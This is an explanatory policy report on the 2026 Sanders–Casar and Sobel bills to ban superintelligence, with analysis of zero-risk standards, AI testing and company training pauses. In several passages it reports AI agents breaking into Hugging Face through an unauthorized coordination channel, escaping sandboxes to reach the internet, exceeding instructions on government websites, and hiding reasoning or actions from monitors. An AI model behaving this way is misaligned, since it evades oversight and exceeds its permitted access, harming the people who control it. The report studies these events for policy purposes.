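Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited that summer's break-ins by AI models. The sponsors introduced the bill on September 23 as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

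The bill has five main parts:

- A permanent ban on superintelligence, and on any system with a "precursor" trait.
- An immediate pause in work on advanced AI, which covers systems whose training used 10²⁵ operations or more.
- A cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, which would write the rules, monitor frontier AI and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.
- Prison sentences of up to 20 years, and for companies a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution.
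- A foreign policy of seeking international agreements and using export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. These conditions for ending the pause are administrative and, unlike those in the 2025 statement, don't require scientific agreement or public consent. The separate ban on superintelligence would continue after the pause ended.

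The 10²⁵ threshold is ten times higher than the one in MIRI's treaty, but it is low by current standards. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, exceeded it. The EU AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above the same threshold pose the most serious kind of risk, but it requires testing and reporting instead of a pause.

### How the definition changed in 20 days

Both versions of the American bill define superintelligence in two ways and make any system that meets either definition illegal. One is based on how the system compares with people, and the other on whether it could overpower them. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from September 3, uses broader wording than their September 23 release, which the Orlando Advocate reprints in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

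| | September 3 summary | Bill as introduced, in the sponsors' description |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people | Matches or exceeds them | Exceeds them |
| How widely | Across a broad range of domains or tasks | Across most domains |
| Systems that someone could easily modify to qualify | Included | Not mentioned |
| Power to do harm | Could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

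The first two changes matter most. Suppose people agreed on a list of ten kinds of thinking, and a model beat humans at three, equaled them at four and trailed them at three. The summary would ban the model because it matches or exceeds humans at seven of the ten, which is arguably a broad range. The introduced version would not, because the model exceeds humans at only three.

Neither version specifies which people to compare a model with. A model may write better contracts than most adults, but worse ones than most lawyers and far worse ones than the best lawyer in the country. The list of domains matters just as much. If algebra, geometry and statistics count as three domains rather than one, a model that is good at mathematics comes closer to covering "most" domains.

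An earlier Senate bill avoids some of this by defining superintelligence more narrowly. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), sponsored by Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. To count as superintelligence under the bill, a system must be able to work alone for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and change itself in ways that could escape human control. This definition excludes chess programs and highly intelligent systems that only answer questions, though the Sanders and Casar bill could prohibit the latter for their intelligence alone. CongressDocket gives the Hawley bill's threshold for advanced AI as 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level in the Sanders and Casar bill.

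### The ban on precursors

Despite the narrower definition of September 23, the bill's precursor clause would probably still restrict today's models after the pause ended. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and the ban on deployment would cover use inside the company that made the system.

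The first of the six is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors wrote in their press release that current models can do both. Reason, a libertarian magazine, concludes from this that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current products. The magazine dislikes the bill, but its reading is hard to dispute.

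A defender could point out that the department must supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company might be able to repair a model and keep it. Some capabilities would be easier to remove than others. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with a virus, though users may find ways around the refusal. AI research consists largely of programming, mathematics and reading papers, so a model that could no longer help with it might be of little use for anything else.

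The bill's ban on possession avoids the Delaney paradox because it treats old and new models alike. A pause on new development alone would let companies keep selling their existing models but stop them from building safer replacements. The possession ban also reaches much further than a pause, since a university that had downloaded a capable open model could be breaking the law by keeping it.

Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, a reckless person knows about a serious risk and goes ahead anyway. The broader penalty may be one of the bill's better features. If only intentional violations were crimes, an executive could avoid criminal liability by never testing for the six traits, much as the manager of the pea factory avoided recalls by never testing for Listeria. An executive who suspected a dangerous ability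 and refused to look for it might be reckless. But the corporate death penalty discourages testing, because a company that finds a forbidden trait in its own model risks losing everything.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the House of Commons on September 8, 2026. The bill would prohibit the development of superintelligence in Britain, regulate its precursors and commit the government to work toward an international agreement. ControlAI drafted the bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes the domestic ban as a first step toward the international agreement. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked the American and British bills to growing fear that powerful systems would escape human control.

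Sobel's bill defines superintelligence by its ability to defeat public authorities, which avoids the difficulties of specifying domains and comparing AI with humans. The bill would allow a model that solved every open problem in mathematics but could not resist the police, and would prohibit one that was mediocre at most things but unstoppable at hacking. This is the right distinction if the concern is loss of control.

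But whether a system meets the definition depends on the authorities' defenses as well as the system's abilities. A system that could overwhelm a town council's computers might fail against the intelligence services. If the government improved its defenses, a banned system could become legal without anyone changing it, and a budget cut could have the opposite effect. Testing would also be difficult, since nobody would let a model try to defeat the real authorities. Examiners would have to build a simulation and argue about whether it was realistic.

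The American bill bans precursors, while ControlAI describes the British draft as monitoring and restricting them. The British approach could let a hospital use a capable model under conditions, and it gives a company less reason to hide what it finds. But regulators would have to decide how much of a dangerous ability is too much, a kind of judgment that a ban is supposed to avoid.

Sobel's bill has little chance of becoming law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that private members' bills, which come from individual MPs instead of the government, very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. The Commons scheduled the second reading, normally the first debate on a bill's principles, for Friday, November 13. On Fridays reserved for private members' bills, a single MP can block a bill by objecting aloud if debate has not finished by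 the afternoon deadline. Whether or not MPs reached Sobel's bill that day, it would have needed the government's help to get much further.

### Testing the definitions on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced his bill. Axios reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. The proposals differ widely in how they would treat such a model.

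| Rule | Would it cover Astra? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations | Almost certainly | How to count later rounds of training |
| American pause at 10²⁵ operations | Almost certainly | The same |
| September 3 summary: matches or exceeds people across a broad range | Probably | How broad, and which people |
| Bill as introduced: exceeds people across most domains | Arguable | Who chooses the domains |
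| American bill: could destroy or disempower humanity | Probably not | Nobody can test it directly |
| American ban on precursors | Yes, if it shares the abilities the sponsors attribute to current models | How much faster research must become |
| Sobel's bill: could defeat public authorities | Probably not | Which authorities, and how well defended |

If Brockman is right, Astra would meet the definition in the September 3 summary almost by definition, since AGI usually means a system that matches people across a broad range of tasks. It might not meet the definition in the introduced version, which requires more than equaling people. Saying that a model may be AGI attracts customers and investors, but under a ban OpenAI would have a strong motive to tell prosecutors that Astra is not AGI.

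The answers for the two tests of power are less certain than the table suggests. OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July, but that is far less than overthrowing a government, and nobody knows how to measure the gap between the two. The computing limits give the clearest answers but are the least useful for judging whether Astra is dangerous.

### What someone still has to measure

If a law bans conduct outright, regulators don't have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, but they still have to decide whether a particular system falls under the ban. A chemist can identify 2-naphthylamine, which Britain banned in 1967, from a sample, whereas applying the American and British bills would require testing what a model can do.

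The result will depend on how hard the tester tries. A model that fails a task when asked once may succeed with better instructions, more time or a set of software tools, so a system that looked legal in January could look illegal in June even though its developer had not changed it. The September 3 summary addressed this by including systems that someone could "easily" modify. AI law could repeat the history of DES in beef liver, because a definition based on abilities gets stricter as tests improve. The American bill combines such a definition with a computing limit, which gets looser as training improves, so the two would diverge unless Congress or the department kept adjusting them.

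METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made one such measurement in November 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Reason asks whether a doubling would count as "greatly" accelerating research. The bill, as reported, gives no number. If the new department chose one, say a 50% increase, it would turn the precursor ban into an ordinary numeric limit. The department would also have to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI.

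Timing makes the problem worse. A company can test a new additive on rats before people eat it, but a test can detect superintelligence only after someone has built it. The bill has the new department supervise the destruction of any such system, apparently for this reason. That could work for a system that is only better than people at most tasks. But a system that meets the other half of the definition could, by assumption, disempower humanity, and might prevent officials from destroying it.

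The best argument for banning precursors and limiting computing is that both measures apply before the dangerous system exists, although the first is vague and the second is crude. An inspector can check a training run against a limit of 10²⁵ operations by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Ten thousand H100 chips at half speed would reach that limit in about 23 days. A company could still try to stay just under the limit or divide the work among several models, so inspectors would need rules about what counts as one system.

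The draft data-center bill that quotes the 2025 statement uses an even simpler proxy. It would impose a moratorium on building new AI data centers. Inspectors can easily spot construction, but the moratorium would let existing data centers keep running, and it would block new ones that might only run low-risk services such as customer-service chatbots.

### Objections to a ban

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, responded on the day of the announcement. Its president, Daniel Castro, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). His argument is that benefits can justify a risk, which the Delaney Clause did not allow for food additives. The argument is stronger for AI because curing a disease is worth more than improving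 a food's color.

The sponsors' best reply is that the companies promised to stop. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes commitments by OpenAI and Meta to halt development if they could not operate their systems safely, and a similar one from Anthropic in 2023. It says that none of them has taken meaningful steps to honor these commitments. The promises support a pause until a company can show adequate safeguards more clearly than they support a permanent ban, because the companies never promised to stop forever. Some of the companies' employees go further and endorse the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games." Swante Scholz, an engineer at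 Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path and said that a ban on developing superintelligence would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

Others object to who would be in charge. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion article in a conservative outlet, accepts that advanced AI could threaten human freedom and security but warns that a cabinet department with power over every advanced model would become a political weapon. It also cites the Postal Service's $9 billion loss to question federal competence, while admitting that running a postal network is different from regulating AI. The political worry is more serious, because a department that grants charters could favor a president's friends, and the sponsors' answer, an advisory board of independent experts, would only advise. The White House influenced the FDA's approval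 of two lipstick dyes, but a court found that the Delaney Clause gave the agency no discretion to approve them. A clear ban on superintelligence would protect the department from similar pressure, but its decisions on charters would still be exposed to it.

The Trump administration opposes prohibiting superintelligence. At the United Nations on September 22, the day before the sponsors introduced their bill, President Trump said, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He also ordered federal documents to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* suggests that he did not know the word had a technical meaning. A statute that banned "superintelligence" without defining it would now be very confusing.

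Earlier that month the administration had helped write a set of G20 principles that advise against new regulators for AI. Forkast quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that governments should not treat every emerging technology as "a first-of-a-kind policy problem". Casar, by contrast, complains that AI has fewer rules than the average food truck. Kratsios's advice is good for AI that reads X-rays or approves loans, which existing agencies already know how to regulate, but it is less clear which of them would handle a model that escaped from a laboratory before anyone had sold it.

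The most difficult objection to the ban is competition with China. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies were a year behind, the ban would only delay superintelligence, by roughly a year or by longer if the Chinese companies had been relying on American advances. The sponsors reply that the bill would make international agreements and export controls part of American policy. But controls on chips could make an agreement harder to reach, because they are a poor way to win the trust of China, whose signature matters most. MIRI's proposal addresses the objection more directly by having the United States and China lead the coalition together, but it requires both governments to agree, while the Sanders bill requires only the American government.

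A country that bans superintelligence without such an agreement is betting that the delay will be long enough to negotiate one. The bet makes sense for someone who thinks superintelligence would probably be fatal, because a year of delay is worth having no matter who builds it, but not for someone who thinks the danger is small and fears Chinese dominance more.

The British government has been less hostile. In February 2026 Lord Leong told the House of Lords that some experts expected AI to exceed human abilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security. He pointed to the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, as a source of advice on serious risks (Hansard, 2026). In September the government declined to support Sobel's bill, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were "exploring"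 narrower measures against threats to national security. More than 100 British lawmakers had already backed ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. That call is easier to support than a ban because it doesn't specify what the regulation would say.

### After the November 2026 elections

In September, when Republicans controlled Congress, the Los Angeles Times said the American bill was unlikely to pass. Casar said before the November elections that the bill should be a top priority for a Democratic Congress. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats then won both chambers. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, responded by calling for a pause, a new regulator and a permanent ban.

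A ban is still unlikely to become law. Both bills were in committee after the election and expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to start again. President Trump could veto a new version, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. Democrats have not agreed among themselves on a ban, and several of the party's possible presidential candidates have been preparing their own plans.

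The election is also weak evidence that voters want superintelligence banned. Landes reports that about 33 of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centers passed with new restrictions. But the campaigns were mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services, so the votes don't necessarily reflect views on human extinction.

In an interview released on November 11, Casar turned to a narrower proposal, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI designs better AI, which then designs better AI again. He thought some Republicans might support it. The narrower target has an advantage over a ban on superintelligence because the activity happens inside a few companies that keep records of it, and an inspector could ask whether people or AI wrote the code and chose the experiments.

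Casar would still need to define recursive self-improvement. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which according to Reason mentions the term once and never defines it. A narrow definition could cover only a laboratory with no human researchers, while a broad one could include an engineer who asks a chatbot to fix a line of code in the next chatbot. AI companies already use chatbots this way every day, so the skinny bill's effect would depend almost entirely on how broadly Congress defined the term.

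## Whether a zero-risk standard would halt frontier AI indefinitely

Under the American bill, the pause on advanced AI would end once a new federal department had staff and rules. A literal zero-risk standard would be much harder to meet, because a developer would have to show that its system could not possibly cause human extinction. If nobody could ever show that, the halt would be permanent.

### The argument in four steps

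1. A company may develop a frontier AI system only after showing that it carries no risk of extinction.
2. Tests cannot show that a risk is zero.
3. No known mathematical proof covers a frontier system acting in the world.
4. Therefore no company may develop a frontier system.

The conclusion follows if the first three steps are true. The first step requires that the risk be zero and that the developer prove it. The burden of proof matters as much as the zero-risk threshold, because if regulators instead had to prove that a system could cause extinction before stopping it, they would usually fail too, and companies could build almost anything.

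A standard can put the burden of proof on developers without requiring zero risk. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, criticizes companies' safety policies for presuming a system is safe until someone finds a dangerous ability in it. He wants developers to provide evidence of safety first, as nuclear operators do. But he asks them to keep the risk of extinction "below an acceptable threshold", so he would reject the first step as written.

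The second step is hardly controversial. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", though he thinks the right choices can make them very small. Under a literal zero-risk standard, that admission would be enough to halt his company's frontier AI development.

The second step will stay true however much testing improves, but the third describes present knowledge and could change.

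### What three million clean trials would show

By the rule of three, a company that wanted to show a failure rate below one in a million would need about three million independent trials without a failure. An AI company could run three million eight-hour trials in 100 days by running 10,000 copies of the model at once, but the trials would not be independent.

Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers that training sets. If one copy handles a situation well, the next copy probably will too, so repeating the test adds little. Statisticians use a rough correction for results that come in similar groups:

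equivalent independent trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of trials, m is the number in each group, and r measures how closely results within a group resemble one another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical). Suppose the company writes 1,000 test scenarios and runs each one 3,000 times, and r is 0.1. Its three million trials are then worth

3,000,000 ÷ (1 + 2,999 × 0.1) ≈ 10,000

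and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 3,300, roughly 300 times worse than one in a million. If every copy always did the same thing in the same scenario, the trials would be worth only 1,000, and the bound would be 1 in 333.

OpenAI's agents violated the assumption of independence more directly in July, when about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorized channel during a test and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Counting them as 1,200 separate trials would have been a serious error.

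The tests must also resemble the situations in which the model will be used. Suppose the tests represent 99% of real use and show a failure rate below 1 in a million there. If the model fails 1 in 100 times in the remaining 1%, its overall failure rate is about 1 in 10,000. Running more of the same tests would not reveal the problem.

A model may also behave differently because it is being watched. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* cites OpenAI's own 2025 research, which found that a model that knows it is monitored can learn to hide its intentions in its written reasoning. A trial counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a failure. The AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times'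 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

No laboratory can run a trial in which failure would mean extinction. Testers look instead for warning signs, such as a model's attempt to escape, and then someone has to estimate how often those signs would lead to disaster. Running more trials does not make that estimate more accurate.

### What guaranteed-safe AI would prove

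The best-known plan for replacing tests with proofs is "guaranteed safe AI". David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Bengio and Russell, set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their method has three parts:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the outside world.
- A safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable.
- A verifier, which checks a proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right.

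For an AI that controls the gates of a dam, the world model would describe how rainfall and gate positions change the water level, and the specification would require the water to stay below the top of the dam. A proof could cover every pattern of rain in the model, including storms no engineer had thought to test, but it would cover a jammed gate only if the model included jammed gates.

A world model can also include probabilities. The proof then gives an upper limit on the chance of harm, which would satisfy a numeric risk limit but not a literal zero-risk standard.

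Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into a program on this approach, and AI has since become much better at writing proofs. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with help from a research version of Claude. The communities behind Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, said they had verified it. If AI can do this, finding a long proof may no longer be the main obstacle to guaranteed safety.

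The world model is a much bigger obstacle. To prove that a general-purpose system could not cause extinction, the developer would have to model every way it might do so, and nobody has equations for how millions of people will respond to a persuasive message or what a stranger will do with the design for a virus.

OpenAI's security tests that autumn showed how a smaller proof could fail. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and could have let an attacker run code on other people's systems. If an engineer had proved beforehand that the agents couldn't get out, assuming that Brotli worked as intended, every line of the proof could have been correct and the agents might still have escaped.

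Supporters can reply that engineers should prove the software correct as well. Engineers have done this for some small programs, including seL4, the core of an operating system, although that proof assumes the hardware works. The method is most promising for narrow jobs, such as running the dam, where the world model can be short enough for people to check. The third step of the argument may therefore become false for some specialized systems long before it does for a general-purpose agent with internet access.

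Even then, the risk would not be literally zero, because although the proof would be certain, the claim that the world model is accurate would be empirical and could be wrong.

### What could end a halt

Most people who want a halt propose a condition for ending it that is easier to meet than zero risk. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), written for MIRI, calls for a worldwide halt on frontier AI until the field has "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk, which they think could take decades. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, instead proposes a series of capability thresholds. Developers would show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each one.

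| Release condition | Who decides | What would meet it | Could it go unmet forever? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal zero | Nobody could | Nothing known | Almost certainly |
| Numeric limit on risk | A legislature or regulator | A credible estimate below the limit | Yes, if the limit is very low |
| Scientific consensus and public support | The 2025 statement does not specify | Broad agreement among experts, and strong support in polls or votes | Yes, because either group can refuse |
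| Working regulator with rules | The government | Staff and published rules | Only if politicians obstruct it |
| Justified confidence | "The field" | Much better understanding and control of AI | Possibly |
| Safeguards at each capability threshold | Shared standards, still to be written | At the first threshold, the ability to monitor the model | Possibly, at any threshold |

The size of a numeric limit determines whether the halt can end. Suppose the chance of extinction would be 1 in 100 if a system's safety argument were flawed. To stay below Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million, the chance of a flaw would have to be less than 1 in a million. No single argument about a new technology is that reliable, though several independent ones together might be. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would require only that the chance of a flaw be below 1 in 100. Many people would find that limit far too high,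 but a developer might one day meet it.

The 2025 statement's condition requires a broad consensus among scientists, who currently disagree. Ziosi and colleagues attribute the "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" partly to the speed of technological change, so a halt might give researchers time to catch up. But the statement does not define a broad consensus, so one side could declare the condition met at 70% agreement while the other waited for 95%.

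The condition in the American bill is the easiest to check but the least informative about safety, because a department could hire its staff and publish its rules while the models remained as dangerous as before. The bill partly makes up for this by requiring companies to obtain a charter afterward, so the debate over evidence would resume when the first company applied.

Barnett and Scher's condition is the most flexible, because it would accept kinds of evidence nobody has thought of yet. They rate the danger of losing control of AI under their preferred plan as "low", and they don't treat the condition as a promise of zero risk. But they don't say who speaks for the field, and a company and its critics would probably disagree about when confidence was justified.

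OpenAI's condition is more specific, at least for the first threshold. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies agree not to exceed a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better. The company suggests measuring that level with perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower scores are better.

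Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a logarithmic version of the measure, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they would be, and he did not propose that range as the ceiling.

Companies use different data, so their perplexity scores are hard to compare. Training after the first stage can also make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured at that stage. A company could therefore stay below an agreed ceiling while its models became more dangerous.

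### What would stop at each stage

Lawmakers would also have to decide which stages of development the zero rule covered.

| Stage | What a literal zero would stop |
|---|---|
| Research | Experiments on frontier models, including many safety experiments |
| Training | Any run that might produce a frontier model |
| Internal use | Work by staff or AI agents with an unreleased model |
| Release | Access through apps and online services |
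| Open weights | Publication of a model's files, which nobody can recall |
| Models already deployed | Every frontier model in use, unless somebody could show that it carried no risk |

A rule that covered only the release of models would not have applied to the break-ins of 2026, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents carried them out during tests. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model inside the company does not eliminate the risk, according to Exame. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that Amodei's proposed law would require companies to assess the risk each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally.

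Applying a zero-risk standard to research would make the release condition even harder to meet. Safety researchers learn a great deal by experimenting on advanced models, and OpenAI gave their work priority when it moved projects into more secure environments in August 2026. A literal zero-risk standard would stop those experiments along with other work on advanced models. Researchers could still work on theory and small models but could not check their results on the systems that worried them.

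Miotti tries to avoid this problem by exempting one international laboratory. Private companies could not train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and they would need to provide evidence of safety for any model above a lower threshold. The international laboratory could exceed the limit if its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that it was safe. Its experiments would still carry some risk, so a literal zero-risk standard would forbid them too.

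The last two rows raise different problems. A company cannot delete the copies of an open model that other people have downloaded. Companies could switch off every deployed frontier model that they host, but this would take away tools that people use at work every day. Lawmakers would be under great pressure to exempt existing models.

### Whether the Delaney paradox would recur

Exempting old models could create the same paradox as exempting old pesticides. Suppose an existing model gives dangerous help in one of every 1,000 attempts to misuse it, and its successor does so in one of every 10,000. With a million attempts a year, barring the successor would result in 1,000 cases of dangerous help instead of 100.

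But the comparison with pesticides is incomplete. Fosetyl-Al did much the same job as older fungicides at a lower estimated risk, whereas a new frontier model can usually do things its predecessor could not, and those new abilities are the main reason people fear extinction. Newer models are also not always better behaved. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI abandoned the release of Astra's immediate successor after it did worse on safety tests, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models had become harder to control.

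A freeze could therefore leave more everyday misuse in place while reducing the risk of extinction. That would be a real drawback, but a standard aimed at preventing extinction would not defeat its own purpose the way the Delaney Clause did when it protected stronger carcinogens.

The paradox would be more serious if old models became more dangerous during the freeze. People might find better ways to misuse them or connect them to more powerful tools, while the rule stopped developers from releasing repaired versions. Defenders might also need newer models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Criminals who ignored the freeze would then have an advantage over hospitals and banks that obeyed it.

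A regulator could reduce these problems by approving a new version that was no more capable than the old one and did better on safety tests. A literal zero-risk standard would prohibit this, because the new version would also carry some risk.

### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work on frontier AI without a law that required it.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | When work could restart |
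|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | The Hugging Face attack | Use of frontier models in research if they could run code or reach the internet | After a check of each project |
| OpenAI, by August 18 | The attack, and signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | After the company had strengthened and tested its research environments |
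| OpenAI, until August 28 | The same | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | After smaller runs had given more evidence of safe behavior |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | A research model's escape to the internet | Training and internal use of its most capable models | When the company was confident in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic, November to January | No incident | The first stage of training for its next model | After at least six weeks, if safety work has gone well enough |

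OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the two triggers for the August pause. The company restarted its largest training run ten days after that announcement, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

Accounts differ on what triggered OpenAI's September pause. OpenAI said that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* linked the pause to agents that had exceeded their instructions on American government websites that summer. Both could have contributed, since OpenAI announced the pause a few hours after disclosing the website incidents.

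In security tests during this pause, agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. It reported that its testers had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This is useful evidence, but it does not rule out a route that is difficult to exploit.

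OpenAI could not have ended its September pause under a literal zero-risk standard, because every flaw the agents found was a reason to suspect that others remained. It restarted because it had repaired the known flaws and improved its monitoring, though it expected to need more pauses later.

Outsiders had little say in that decision. OpenAI wanted to resume training, and it also judged whether it had met its own condition. It publicly described the restart on October 23, about three weeks after it happened. It told METR and Redwood that it had repaired every flaw they had found that affected its production safeguards, but neither had verified this.

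Anthropic's delay is longer but also partial. Smaller experiments continue and will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company has moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei describes the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

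Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. If a company could produce a new model every 90 days and did no work during the wait, a 14-day wait would reduce the number of models by about 13%, and a 90-day wait would halve it. The real effect would be smaller, because staff can keep working with the previous model.

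By early December, OpenAI had resumed training frontier models and released GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's delay was still in force, and the company said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

These episodes are good evidence that companies can stop for days or weeks when they have a list of repairs to make, but much weaker evidence about a halt of several years. The companies chose the timing, kept much of their other work going and knew roughly what they had to do before restarting. Even so, OpenAI said the September pause came at "a real competitive cost" and complained that it did not know whether its rivals followed similar standards. Its expanded monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

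### Whether an indefinite halt would be right

Supporters of a long halt can accept most of the four-step argument and welcome its conclusion. They think nobody should build a system until someone can show that it is safe, because people can end a halt that has lasted too long but can't undo the building of a fatal system. Barnett and Scher judge that every path they studied has an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, except preparing for a halt and then carrying it out.

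The companies accept part of this reasoning. OpenAI writes that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered human control of the future. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Both statements allow for a permanent halt, but the companies themselves would judge whether it is necessary.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he would notice if it couldn't. Thezvi also asks whether Amodei would consider an indefinite pause desirable if every relevant developer joined. The question is fair because an answer would separate Amodei's doubts about enforcement from his view of the risk.

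Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Barnett and Scher list delayed benefits and the difficulty of implementation among the drawbacks of their own plan.

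A halt on frontier AI would not prevent all of those benefits. Miotti points out that most AI research with practical uses, such as detecting cancer, does not involve building ever larger general-purpose systems. But if the cures Amodei hopes for require AI much more capable than today's, a permanent halt would prevent them.

The safety gained by waiting can also shrink over time. If launching superintelligence today carried a 20% chance of extinction, and each decade of research halved that chance, the first decade would remove ten percentage points of risk and the fifth about 0.6. If the benefits forgone each decade stayed about the same, someone who weighed them against the reduction in risk would eventually want to end the halt. A zero-risk standard would keep the halt in place indefinitely, because repeated halving never brings the risk to zero.

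A halt in one country or company is easier to criticize. A report summarized in an article from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that a single laboratory would achieve much less by pausing alone, because it would fall behind competitors that continued. The report proposes that frontier laboratories in several countries stop together under the same conditions, with effective verification.

Even a worldwide halt would have to last as long as its release condition went unmet. If each year brought a 1% chance that somebody secretly broke the agreement and built a dangerous system, the chance of a breach within 50 years would be about 39%. If researchers could meet the release condition in ten years, the chance of a breach before then would be about 10%. The people who broke the agreement would probably be less careful than those who obeyed it.
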